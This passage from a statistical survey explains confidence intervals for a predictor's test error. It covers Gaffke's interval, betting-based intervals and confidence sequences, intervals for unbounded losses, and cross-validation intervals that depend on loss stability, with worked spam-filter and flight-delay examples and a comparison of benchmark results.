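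Gaffke's interval always lies inside the interval that fixed bets would give if the gamblers could choose λ for each candidate after seeing all the losses. For 0–1 loss, this hindsight interval is the Chernoff interval. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* proves that the corresponding one-sided test, with λ chosen in hindsight, is valid at every n, even for dependent losses, as long as each loss has the required mean given all the others.

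In comparisons so far, no valid method has given a narrower interval than Gaffke's on every test set, but Gaffke's interval can be improved in theory. For every n ≥ 3, Ming and colleagues construct a valid 95% interval that never extends beyond Gaffke's and is strictly shorter for some test sets. They describe the gain as too small to matter in typical applications. Every lower limit ranks possible test sets from weakest to strongest evidence of a high mean. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026) show in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* that no valid limit using Gaffke's ranking is higher than Gaffke's, so a better method must rank some test sets differently.

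Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found that the deterministic GE-betting interval was often wider than Gaffke's at smaller n for six ordinary distributions, and generally narrower for three distributions with very low variance. The randomized GE-betting interval was usually the narrowest of all, but, as with randomized binomial intervals, two analysts can get different answers from the same data. The deterministic version has some of the same problem because its bets depend on the order of the losses. Developers who reshuffled the test set until they liked the interval would lose the guarantee. For an ordinary test set with independent examples, Gaffke's interval seems the better default.

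The interval is also easy to compute now. Its endpoints have no closed form, but Abraham published Python and R packages that find them. When the loss takes only a few distinct values, the packages do this in under a millisecond, and the running time doesn't grow with n.

### Small test sets

Five examples give little information about the test error, even with an interval whose coverage is guaranteed at every n. Abraham measured how much wider this guarantee makes the interval for a loss that is 0, 1/2 or 1, such as a grade of right, partly right or wrong. Every outcome can be listed when n is small, so he calculated exact coverages instead of simulating them, for 3,321 distributions of the three values. The table gives each 95% interval's lowest coverage and average width over these distributions.

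| Interval | Lowest coverage (%), n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 | Mean width, n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 0.648 | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas) | 99.1 | 98.2 | 94.6 | 0.797 | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student t | 6.1 | 11.8 | 31.4 | 0.619 | 0.451 | 0.251 |

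(The betting interval's 94.6% reflects approximations in the calculation, which used a grid of candidates and averaged over eight orderings of the data.)

Gaffke's interval is on average only 5–7% wider than the t interval, whose coverage can be as low as 6%. Coverage is this low when the distribution is concentrated almost entirely at one value, so that most samples contain no variation. The extra width is a small increase for protection against those cases. But with 10 examples the average width is still almost half the range, and no method can shrink it much without giving up the coverage guarantee.

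The extra width is larger when the losses barely vary. If every test loss is the same number c, Gaffke's 95% interval runs from c·0.025^(1/n) to 1 − (1 − c)·0.025^(1/n), so its width is about 3.7/n. With c = 0.05 and 1,000 examples, it runs from 0.0498 to 0.0535. It extends much farther above 0.05 than below because an unseen loss of 1 would move the mean far more than an unseen loss of 0. The width 3.7/n equals the central-limit width when n is about 0.9/σ². For the graded loss with σ = 0.08, that is about 140 examples, compared with about 1,900 for the corresponding term of the empirical Bernstein interval.

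### Losses with no known upper limit

All of these intervals assume that the losses have a known range. Bahadur and Savage proved that no useful interval is valid for every loss distribution, so some assumption is needed, but milder assumptions than a known range are enough.

Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025) assume only that the kurtosis is below a known number. They widen the central-limit interval by using a higher normal quantile, which accounts for a bound on the error of the normal approximation, and a second factor, which accounts for the chance that the sample variance is too low. The kurtosis bound limits both the error and this chance, because it limits how much of the variance can come from rare, extreme losses. The two corrections make the interval valid at every n, and they vanish as n grows, so the interval approaches the central-limit interval.

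If the kurtosis is at most 9, the Berry–Esseen bound of 2.44/√n stays above 2.5% until n is about 9,500. With fewer examples, no finite quantile is high enough, so the interval is the whole real line. Sharper bounds on the normal approximation lower this threshold, but they cannot bring it down to 31. A loss that takes two values and has a kurtosis of 9 takes the rarer value 9.2% of the time, so a test set of 31 examples contains only the common value with probability just over 5%. A valid interval must then allow for a rare value of any size, so it has no finite upper limit. The true minimum test-set size for a finite interval is somewhere between 31 and 9,500, and most of that gap is probably due to looseness in the proofs.

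Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada get the central-limit width for unbounded losses from either a known sub-Gaussian bound, meaning the tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with a given variance, or a known bound on some moment above the second. Capping the losses is the simplest way to see why a moment bound suffices. Suppose the developers know that E[Z^p] ≤ M for some p > 2. Before testing, they choose a cap B and replace every loss above B with B. The capped losses lie between 0 and B, and the developers compute an interval for their mean. The cap can only lower the mean, and by at most M/B^(p−1), so adding that amount to the upper limit makes the interval valid for R.

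The interval reaches the central-limit width only if both extra terms shrink faster than 1/√n. The correction for the cap is M/B^(p−1), so B must grow faster than n^(1/(2(p−1))). The allowance for losses that didn't appear in the test set is of order B/n, so B must grow more slowly than √n. B can meet both conditions when p > 2. At p = 2, B would have to grow both faster and more slowly than √n, so a bound on the variance alone isn't enough for this argument.

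The model that predicts delivery times has an average squared error of 100. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the squared error has a standard deviation of 141, and the central-limit margin with 1,000 deliveries is 8.8. Suppose the developers assume that E[Z⁴] is at most 10¹¹, about ten times its true value. With p = 4, a more careful calculation reduces the correction to about a tenth of M/B³, so with a cap of 2,000 the correction is about 1.3. Gaffke's upper limit for the capped loss, plus this correction, is about 14 above the held-out average. If the developers know only that the squared error can't exceed 14,400, Gaffke's upper limit is about 54 above the held-out average.

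A sub-Gaussian bound suits some losses better than others. The absolute error of this model is sub-Gaussian, but its squared error isn't.

Gaffke's lower limit for nonnegative losses doesn't require a known upper bound on the loss, because it adds only an imaginary loss of 0 to the sample. Ming and colleagues tested it on samples of 30 observations from seven unbounded distributions. At a nominal level of 5%, the test rejected the true mean in 1.6–2.8% of samples, so it is fairly conservative for such data.

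### Dependence and repeated looks

Betting intervals are valid as long as each loss has expected value R given all the earlier losses, which is a weaker condition than independence. Gaffke's interval doesn't have this property, and Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas treat this difference as a main reason to prefer betting.

This relaxation adds nothing for error rates. The expected value of a loss that can only be 0 or 1 determines its distribution, so if that expected value is always R given the past, the losses are independent. For graded losses, the condition lets the spread and shape of the loss distribution depend on the past. It does not cover groups of messages from the same spam campaign, because a filter that misses the first will probably miss the next, so the expected loss given the past is no longer R.

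The condition is more useful when developers choose examples adaptively. They might use the first results to decide which messages to label next, sampling suspicious ones more often and giving each a smaller weight to compensate. The weighted losses are then no longer independent, but they still have the right conditional mean. The developers also need a known upper limit on the weights.

A second use is sampling from a fixed archive. If the developers label 1,000 messages from an archive of 2,000, the error rate on the archive is easier to estimate than R, because half of the archive is already labeled. The central-limit margin shrinks by a factor of √((N − n)/(N − 1)) = 0.71, where N is the size of the archive, from ±0.0135 to ±0.0095. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas adapt GE-betting to this case and prove that its width converges to the smaller central-limit width, as long as n is a fixed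 share of N. In simulations with archives of 4,000 items, the widths stayed close to the smaller central-limit width for six ordinary distributions.

Repeated looks at the results are a more frequent problem. Suppose the developers recompute a 95% central-limit interval after every 100 messages and stop as soon as they like the result. Each interval has about 95% coverage, but the probability that at least one of the first ten misses R is about 19%. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain R at once with probability at least 1 − α. With a confidence sequence, the developers can look whenever they want and stop for any reason without losing this guarantee.

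Betting produces confidence sequences because of Ville's inequality, which strengthens Markov's. In a fair game, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 2/α is at most α/2. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed their method in this sequential setting first and treated a fixed test-set size as a special case.

GE and STaR, the most efficient bets for a single sample size, depend on the planned n. Recomputing the interval at a different n changes the bets that the gambler would already have placed, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas avoid this problem by dividing the initial wealth among several accounts, each of which follows the GE rule for its own checkpoint. They used 29 accounts for up to 10,000 examples, with each checkpoint about 30% later than the last.

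An account that starts with 1/29 of the wealth has to multiply it by 1,160, instead of 40, to reach the same threshold. The corresponding normal quantile is 3.13 instead of 1.96, so in large samples the interval at a checkpoint is at most about 1.6 times the central-limit width. Simulations used 40 test sequences from each of nine distributions, and in 348 of the 360 sequences all 10,000 intervals contained the true mean. For the six ordinary distributions, the final intervals were 15–28% narrower than the best of three earlier confidence sequences. For one of the three low-variance distributions, an earlier method gave a narrower interval.

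A confidence sequence remains valid if developers choose when to stop testing one fixed filter, but not if they use the early results to change the filter.

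## Intervals from cross-validation

The intervals in the earlier sections need test examples that were not used in training. Suppose the spam filter's developers have only 1,000 labelled messages. If they train on 900 and test on the other 100, an observed error rate of 5% has a central-limit margin of ±0.043. Cross-validation uses every message for both training and testing, which reduces the margin to ±0.0135 if the learning algorithm is stable enough.

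In *k-fold cross-validation*, the developers divide the data into k equal folds. They train a predictor on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. With k = 10, they train ten filters on 900 messages each and collect 1,000 losses, one per message. The average of these losses is the cross-validation estimate, R̂ₖ. In leave-one-out cross-validation, k equals n, so each fold is a single example.

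### Why the losses are dependent

No filter is scored on a message it was trained on, but the 1,000 losses still depend on each other. Any two of the ten filters share 800 of their 900 training messages. Each message is a test message for one filter and a training message for the other nine, so message 1 influences the loss on message 500 and vice versa.

The central-limit and concentration intervals both need independent losses, so neither applies directly. Estimating the variance of R̂ₖ from the data doesn't solve the problem in general, because no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution, a result of Bengio and Grandvalet that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues cite.

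Within one fold, however, the losses are independent once the training set is fixed, which is enough for a crude interval with a finite-sample guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1, let Dⱼ be fold j's average loss minus the true error of the filter tested on it. By Hoeffding's lemma, E[e^(λDⱼ)] ≤ e^(λ²k/(8n)). Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The average of D₁, …, Dₖ therefore obeys the same bound, however strongly the folds depend on each other. The resulting interval is

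R̂ₖ ± √(k ln(2/α)/(2n)).

With ten folds of 100 messages, the margin is 0.136, the same as Hoeffding's margin for a single test set of 100. The other nine folds do not narrow the interval under this argument, and for leave-one-out the interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Three targets

A cross-validation interval could be meant to contain any of three quantities:

- the test error R of one trained predictor, usually the one that the developers train on all n examples and release
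- the *k-fold test error* Rₖ, which is the average true error of the k predictors trained during cross-validation
- the *expected error* of the learning algorithm, which is the average true error over all the training sets of a given size that the developers might have drawn.

The developers care about the first, since they will release one particular filter. Someone choosing between algorithms for repeated use on new data would want the third. The k-fold test error, Rₖ, matters mainly because it's the easiest to analyze. Both the interval and Rₖ change with each new sample of 1,000 messages, so coverage is the share of samples whose interval contains that sample's own Rₖ.

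Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the first and third targets are nearly interchangeable when the algorithm's error approaches its limit faster than 1/√n. For flexible learners such as random forests with many features, they can differ substantially. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, cite work by Luo and Barber showing that inference about the expected error is often difficult even when inference about Rₖ is easy.

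Rₖ differs from the other two for another reason. The ten filters learn from 900 messages each, while the released filter learns from all 1,000 and is probably a little better. If the error falls slowly as the data grow, this gap shrinks more slowly than the interval's margin, which shrinks like 1/√n, so the gap matters more. Suppose that with 10,000 messages the ten filters have a true error of 5.0% and the released filter has 4.8%. The standard error is then 0.22 percentage points, so an interval that covers 5.0% in 95% of samples covers 4.8% in only about 85% of them.

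### A central limit theorem for cross-validation

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, found a condition under which the dependence between the losses stops mattering in large samples. Write h(z, D) for the loss on example z of the predictor trained on data D. The *centered loss* subtracts that predictor's true error:

h′(z, D) = h(z, D) − E[h(Z, D) | D].

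Now replace one example in D with a fresh draw, and call the result D*. The *loss stability* is

γ = E[(h′(Z, D) − h′(Z, D*))²],

where Z is a new test example. A small γ means that no single training example changes the centered losses much. Centering matters because a swapped training example that made the filter equally worse on every message would change R̂ₖ and Rₖ by the same amount, and the interval would still contain its target.

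Let h̄(Z) be the loss on Z averaged over training sets, and let σ² be its variance across test examples. The theorem assumes independent draws from one population and a mild condition that keeps rare extreme values of h̄(Z) from dominating σ². If

nγ/σ² → 0,

then √n(R̂ₖ − Rₖ)/σ converges to a standard normal distribution.

The proof splits each centered loss into a part that depends only on the test example and a remainder that also depends on the training set. The first parts are independent, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies to them. For the remainders, swapping out a single training example limits how far any two can move together. The covariance between remainders from different folds is at most γ, and the variance of each remainder is at most n(1 − 1/k)γ/2. Adding these up, the remainders contribute at most

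(3/2) · n(1 − 1/k)γ

to the variance of √n(R̂ₖ − Rₖ). This is negligible compared with σ² exactly when the stability condition holds.

For a learner that converges to an imperfect predictor, σ² stays roughly constant, so γ must shrink faster than 1/n. Bayle and colleagues list stochastic gradient descent, nearest-neighbor methods, decision trees and ensembles among the learners for which researchers have proved that stability improves with more data. Even a learner that overfits can be stable. For example, the one-nearest-neighbor rule makes no mistakes on its training data, but replacing one example affects only the few test points closest to it. With a fixed number of folds, such as ten, a weaker condition is enough.

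*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes stability as a natural condition that reasonable procedures often satisfy. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) shows that when the loss has low variance, a form of loss stability is necessary for cross-validation to be accurate. This condition requires the loss values to be stable, not the predictors.

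The interval is R̂ₖ ± z·s/√n, where s² is the average squared deviation of all n losses from R̂ₖ. Alternatively, s² can be the average of the within-fold variances, except in leave-one-out, where each fold contains only one example. Under the stability condition, both choices of s² are consistent estimates of σ², so the interval is asymptotically exact for Rₖ. The first choice also needs a mild extra condition.

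For 0–1 loss, s² = R̂ₖ(1 − R̂ₖ), so this is the Wald interval, computed as if the 1,000 messages were a separate test set. It therefore also has zero width when there are no mistakes. The Clopper–Pearson formula would avoid this, but it would lose its usual finite-sample guarantee because the number of mistakes no longer has a binomial distribution.

### Experiments with stable learners

Bayle and colleagues tested the interval on two large datasets. The task on Higgs is to classify simulated particle collisions from 28 features. The task on FlightDelays is to predict the arrival delay of US flights, on a logarithmic scale, from the scheduled times, distance and airline. They trained a random forest and a neural network on both datasets, logistic regression on Higgs, and ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) on FlightDelays.

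For each of eight sample sizes from 700 to 11,000, they drew 500 training sets and computed 95% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. They compared these with intervals from a single 90–10 split and with four popular t intervals from repeated splitting. Each method's target was the average true error of the predictors it trained. They measured the true errors on five million other Higgs examples and on the whole FlightDelays dataset.

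The new interval's coverage was close to 95% for all six combinations of learner and dataset, even with 700 examples. With 500 repetitions, the standard error of a coverage estimate is about one percentage point, which is too large to detect small shortfalls. Among the competitors, only the uncorrected t interval from repeated random splits had coverage clearly below 95%. The new interval was the narrowest in every case. The single-split interval should be about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as wide, since it uses a tenth of the losses. Leave-one-out intervals for ridge regression were nearly identical to the ten-fold ones.

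Bayle and colleagues deliberately made the learners in these experiments stable. The forests used trees with a single split, and the other models had strong penalties. Few developers would choose such settings for accuracy, so the experiments confirm the theorem but are weaker evidence about ordinary practice.

### A concentration interval for ridge regression

Concentration inequalities for cross-validation require a numerical bound on the learner's stability, not just a guarantee that stability improves with n. In *Stability revisited*, Celisse and Guedj (2016) derived such an inequality for leave-one-out cross-validation with ridge regression. It holds at every sample size and applies to the test error of the predictor trained on all n examples.

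Bayle and colleagues computed this interval for FlightDelays. They report that its narrowest version was 91 times as wide as their own widest interval when the features were standardized, and 5 × 10¹⁴ times as wide when they were not.

The bound uses three quantities: the largest absolute value of the target, B_Y; the largest length of a feature vector, B_X; and the ridge penalty λ. With u = B_X²/λ, and a free parameter of the theorem set close to zero, the margin is approximately

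B_Y² · G · √(2e(1 + ln(1/α))/n), where G = u(1 + u)(55.5 + 23.2u).

Bounding the stability widens the margin by the factor G, which grows with the cube of u when u is large. After centering, B_Y was 8.03, and B_X was 13.17 with standardized features. The penalty was one million on the scale of the sum of squared errors, so λ in this formula is 1,000,000/n, or about 1,430 for n = 700. These values give u = 0.12, G = 7.9 and a margin of 90.2.

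That is the figure Bayle and colleagues report as the full width. If 90.2 is really the distance to each endpoint, as the formula implies, the interval is about 180 wide and the ratio is 182 instead of 91. Their own widest interval was 0.99 wide, which at n = 700 corresponds to squared errors with a standard deviation of about 6.7. The ratio of the margins then splits into three factors:

| Cause | Factor |
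|---|---|
| The bound has B_Y² = 64.5 in place of the loss's standard deviation, 6.7 | 9.7 |
| The bound on the stability, G | 7.9 |
| The inequality's constant, 4.66, in place of the normal quantile, 1.96 | 2.4 |

For a fixed predictor, the Chernoff interval is 1.39 times as wide as the central-limit interval. Only the last factor resembles this ratio, and it is larger than 1.39.

Without standardization, B_X is 4,200 because some features, such as flight distance, take values in the thousands. This raises u from 0.12 to about 12,000. G contains the cube of u, so it reaches about 4 × 10¹³, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. The concentration interval is therefore extremely sensitive to the units of distance. Bayle and colleagues' interval hardly changed, with a maximum width of 0.98.

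More data doesn't help either, because at a fixed penalty on the sum of squares, λ shrinks as n grows, so u rises. With 11,000 flights and standardized features, the formula gives a margin of about 1,590.

The factor of 91 applies to this bound for this learner, not to finite-sample guarantees under cross-validation in general. If the analysts clip the predictions to between −8.03 and 8.03, no squared error can exceed 258, and the fold-by-fold Hoeffding interval above has a margin of about 42 for ten folds and n = 700. This interval doesn't require the learner to be stable, and its margin is less than half of 90.2, but its target is Rₖ and it is still far too wide to be useful.

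### A benchmark of thirteen methods

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such intervals so far, covering 13 methods based on cross-validation, random splitting or the bootstrap. They used 19 data sources: the Higgs data, eight artificial simulators, three simulations matched to medical datasets, and seven from a language model fine-tuned to generate new rows of real tables. The eight losses included 0–1 loss, log loss, squared error and a version of squared error that limits the effect of outliers.

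They drew 500 datasets for each setting, with 100 to 10,000 examples, and approximated the true errors with 100,000 further examples. They ran the slower methods only on the smaller datasets. They tested every method on linear models, penalized linear models, decision trees and random forests, and also tested the best methods on boosted trees, a neural network and a high-dimensional problem.

Every method did badly under squared error on three of the regression sources, which had extreme outliers or highly correlated features. The main results exclude these sources, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. Coverage on the three sources improved considerably with losses less sensitive to outliers.

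Five methods combined reasonable coverage with reasonable width:

| Method | Models to train | Coverage | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 90–10 split | 1 | about 4 points too low on average | wide |
| Bayle and colleagues' interval | 5 or 10 | somewhat too low, worst for decision trees | narrow |
| Corrected resampled t | 25 | close to 95% | moderate |
| Conservative Z | 105 | marginally better than corrected t | somewhat wider |
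| Nested cross-validation | 75 | good, but poor for the neural network | slightly too wide on small data |

Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t interval repeats a random 90–10 split K times and takes the variance of the K average losses. It multiplies that variance by 1/K + 1/9, which amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.1 between any two splits, rather than by 1/K, which would treat the splits as independent. With 25 repetitions, the interval is 1.9 times as wide as the uncorrected one and, if the assumed correlation is right, nearly a quarter wider than Bayle and colleagues' interval.

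The conservative Z method repeatedly splits the data in half, computes an estimate on each half, and estimates the variance from their difference. Estimates from half the data are noisier, so the interval tends to be too wide. Nested cross-validation runs a second cross-validation inside each training set and compares its estimate with the average loss on the held-out fold to estimate how far cross-validation estimates typically are from the true test error.

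For datasets of about 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation with at least 25 repetitions of five folds (625 models) or the conservative Z interval with 510 models. For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected resampled t interval with at least 25 repetitions, or the conservative Z interval with 105 models for slightly better coverage.

Bayle and colleagues' interval has a proof of asymptotic exactness, which the three recommended methods lack. The results are consistent with the theorem, because the interval's coverage of Rₖ stayed stable. Its coverage of the other two targets fell as n grew for learners that were still improving with more data, as in the example with 10,000 messages. For decision trees, coverage also fell as the number of folds rose and was lowest for leave-one-out. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suspect that their untuned trees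 were sensitive to single training examples, which would violate the stability condition, but they call for further study.

For developers who will release a filter trained on all their data, the corrected t interval seems the better choice, since 25 training runs are usually feasible for models of this size. If a single run takes a lot of compute, the benchmark is less useful. Its largest datasets had 10,000 examples, and Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues say that a simple held-out test set becomes more plausible for larger datasets.

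### When stability fails

Bayle and colleagues' 2020 experiments also included less stable learners. They let the forest's trees grow to a depth of six and cut the neural network's penalty from 100 to 0.0001. They tested which of the two predicted flight delays better, using the difference between their losses in place of the loss. Every test except the one from a single split had a false positive rate above its nominal 5%. The variance of √n(R̂ₖ − Rₖ)/σ, which should be 1, was much larger.

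Intervals for each model separately remained good, because the condition compares nγ with σ², and σ² is much larger for a single model's loss than for the difference in loss between two models that make mostly the same errors.

In 2025, Bayle, Janson and Mackey proved that this can happen even when both models are individually stable. They studied the Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks coefficients and sets small ones to zero, and a simpler relative called *soft-thresholding*. Soft-thresholding moves every least-squares coefficient toward zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, and sets coefficients smaller than the threshold in absolute value to zero. They compared two versions of soft-thresholding whose thresholds, of order 1/√n, differ by order 1/n.

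The rates follow from what happens to one coefficient:

- If the true coefficient isn't zero, the two estimates nearly always differ by exactly the difference between the thresholds, so replacing a training example changes nothing.
- If the true coefficient is zero, its least-squares estimate is also of order 1/√n, so it may land near the threshold. Replacing one training example moves it by about 1/n, which carries it across with probability of order 1/√n. The gap between the two versions then changes by about 1/n.

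The squared change is of order 1/n², so γ is of order 1/n² × 1/√n. The variance σ² of the loss difference is only of order 1/n², so the ratio nγ/σ² grows like √n instead of shrinking to zero. For either version alone, σ² is constant and the ratio shrinks like 1/n.

In simulations with ten features, six of them irrelevant, and training sets of 90 to 90,000 examples, the estimated variance was too small for the comparison, and the intervals covered far too rarely. The errors still looked normally distributed, so plotting them would not have revealed the problem. Choosing the Lasso's penalty by an inner cross-validation gave the same result. A single irrelevant feature is enough to break the condition. Ridge regression, which never sets coefficients to zero, satisfied it in the comparison too.

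The 2025 paper offers a fallback that needs only the individual intervals, a 97.5% interval for each model's error. The lower bound on the difference is the first model's lower endpoint minus the second's upper endpoint, and the upper bound is the first's upper endpoint minus the second's lower endpoint. By the union bound, the resulting interval covers the difference with probability at least 95% in large samples.

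The fallback interval is wider because it ignores how similar the two models' errors are. Suppose two filters each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 messages but disagree on only ten. The usual interval for the difference in error rates has a margin of 0.006, and the fallback has a margin of 0.031. Developers most often compare two versions of the same filter, and the fallback could rarely tell them apart.

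Bayle, Janson and Mackey leave open whether a narrower interval is possible when only the individual models are stable, and whether coverage always fails without loss stability. They also give no broad, easily checked criterion for when a comparison is stable. Methods built since 2020 still depend on loss stability. For example, *Model Class Selection* (2025), which looks for the classes of models that contain a near-best predictor, assumes a weak form of it to justify its cross-validated tests.
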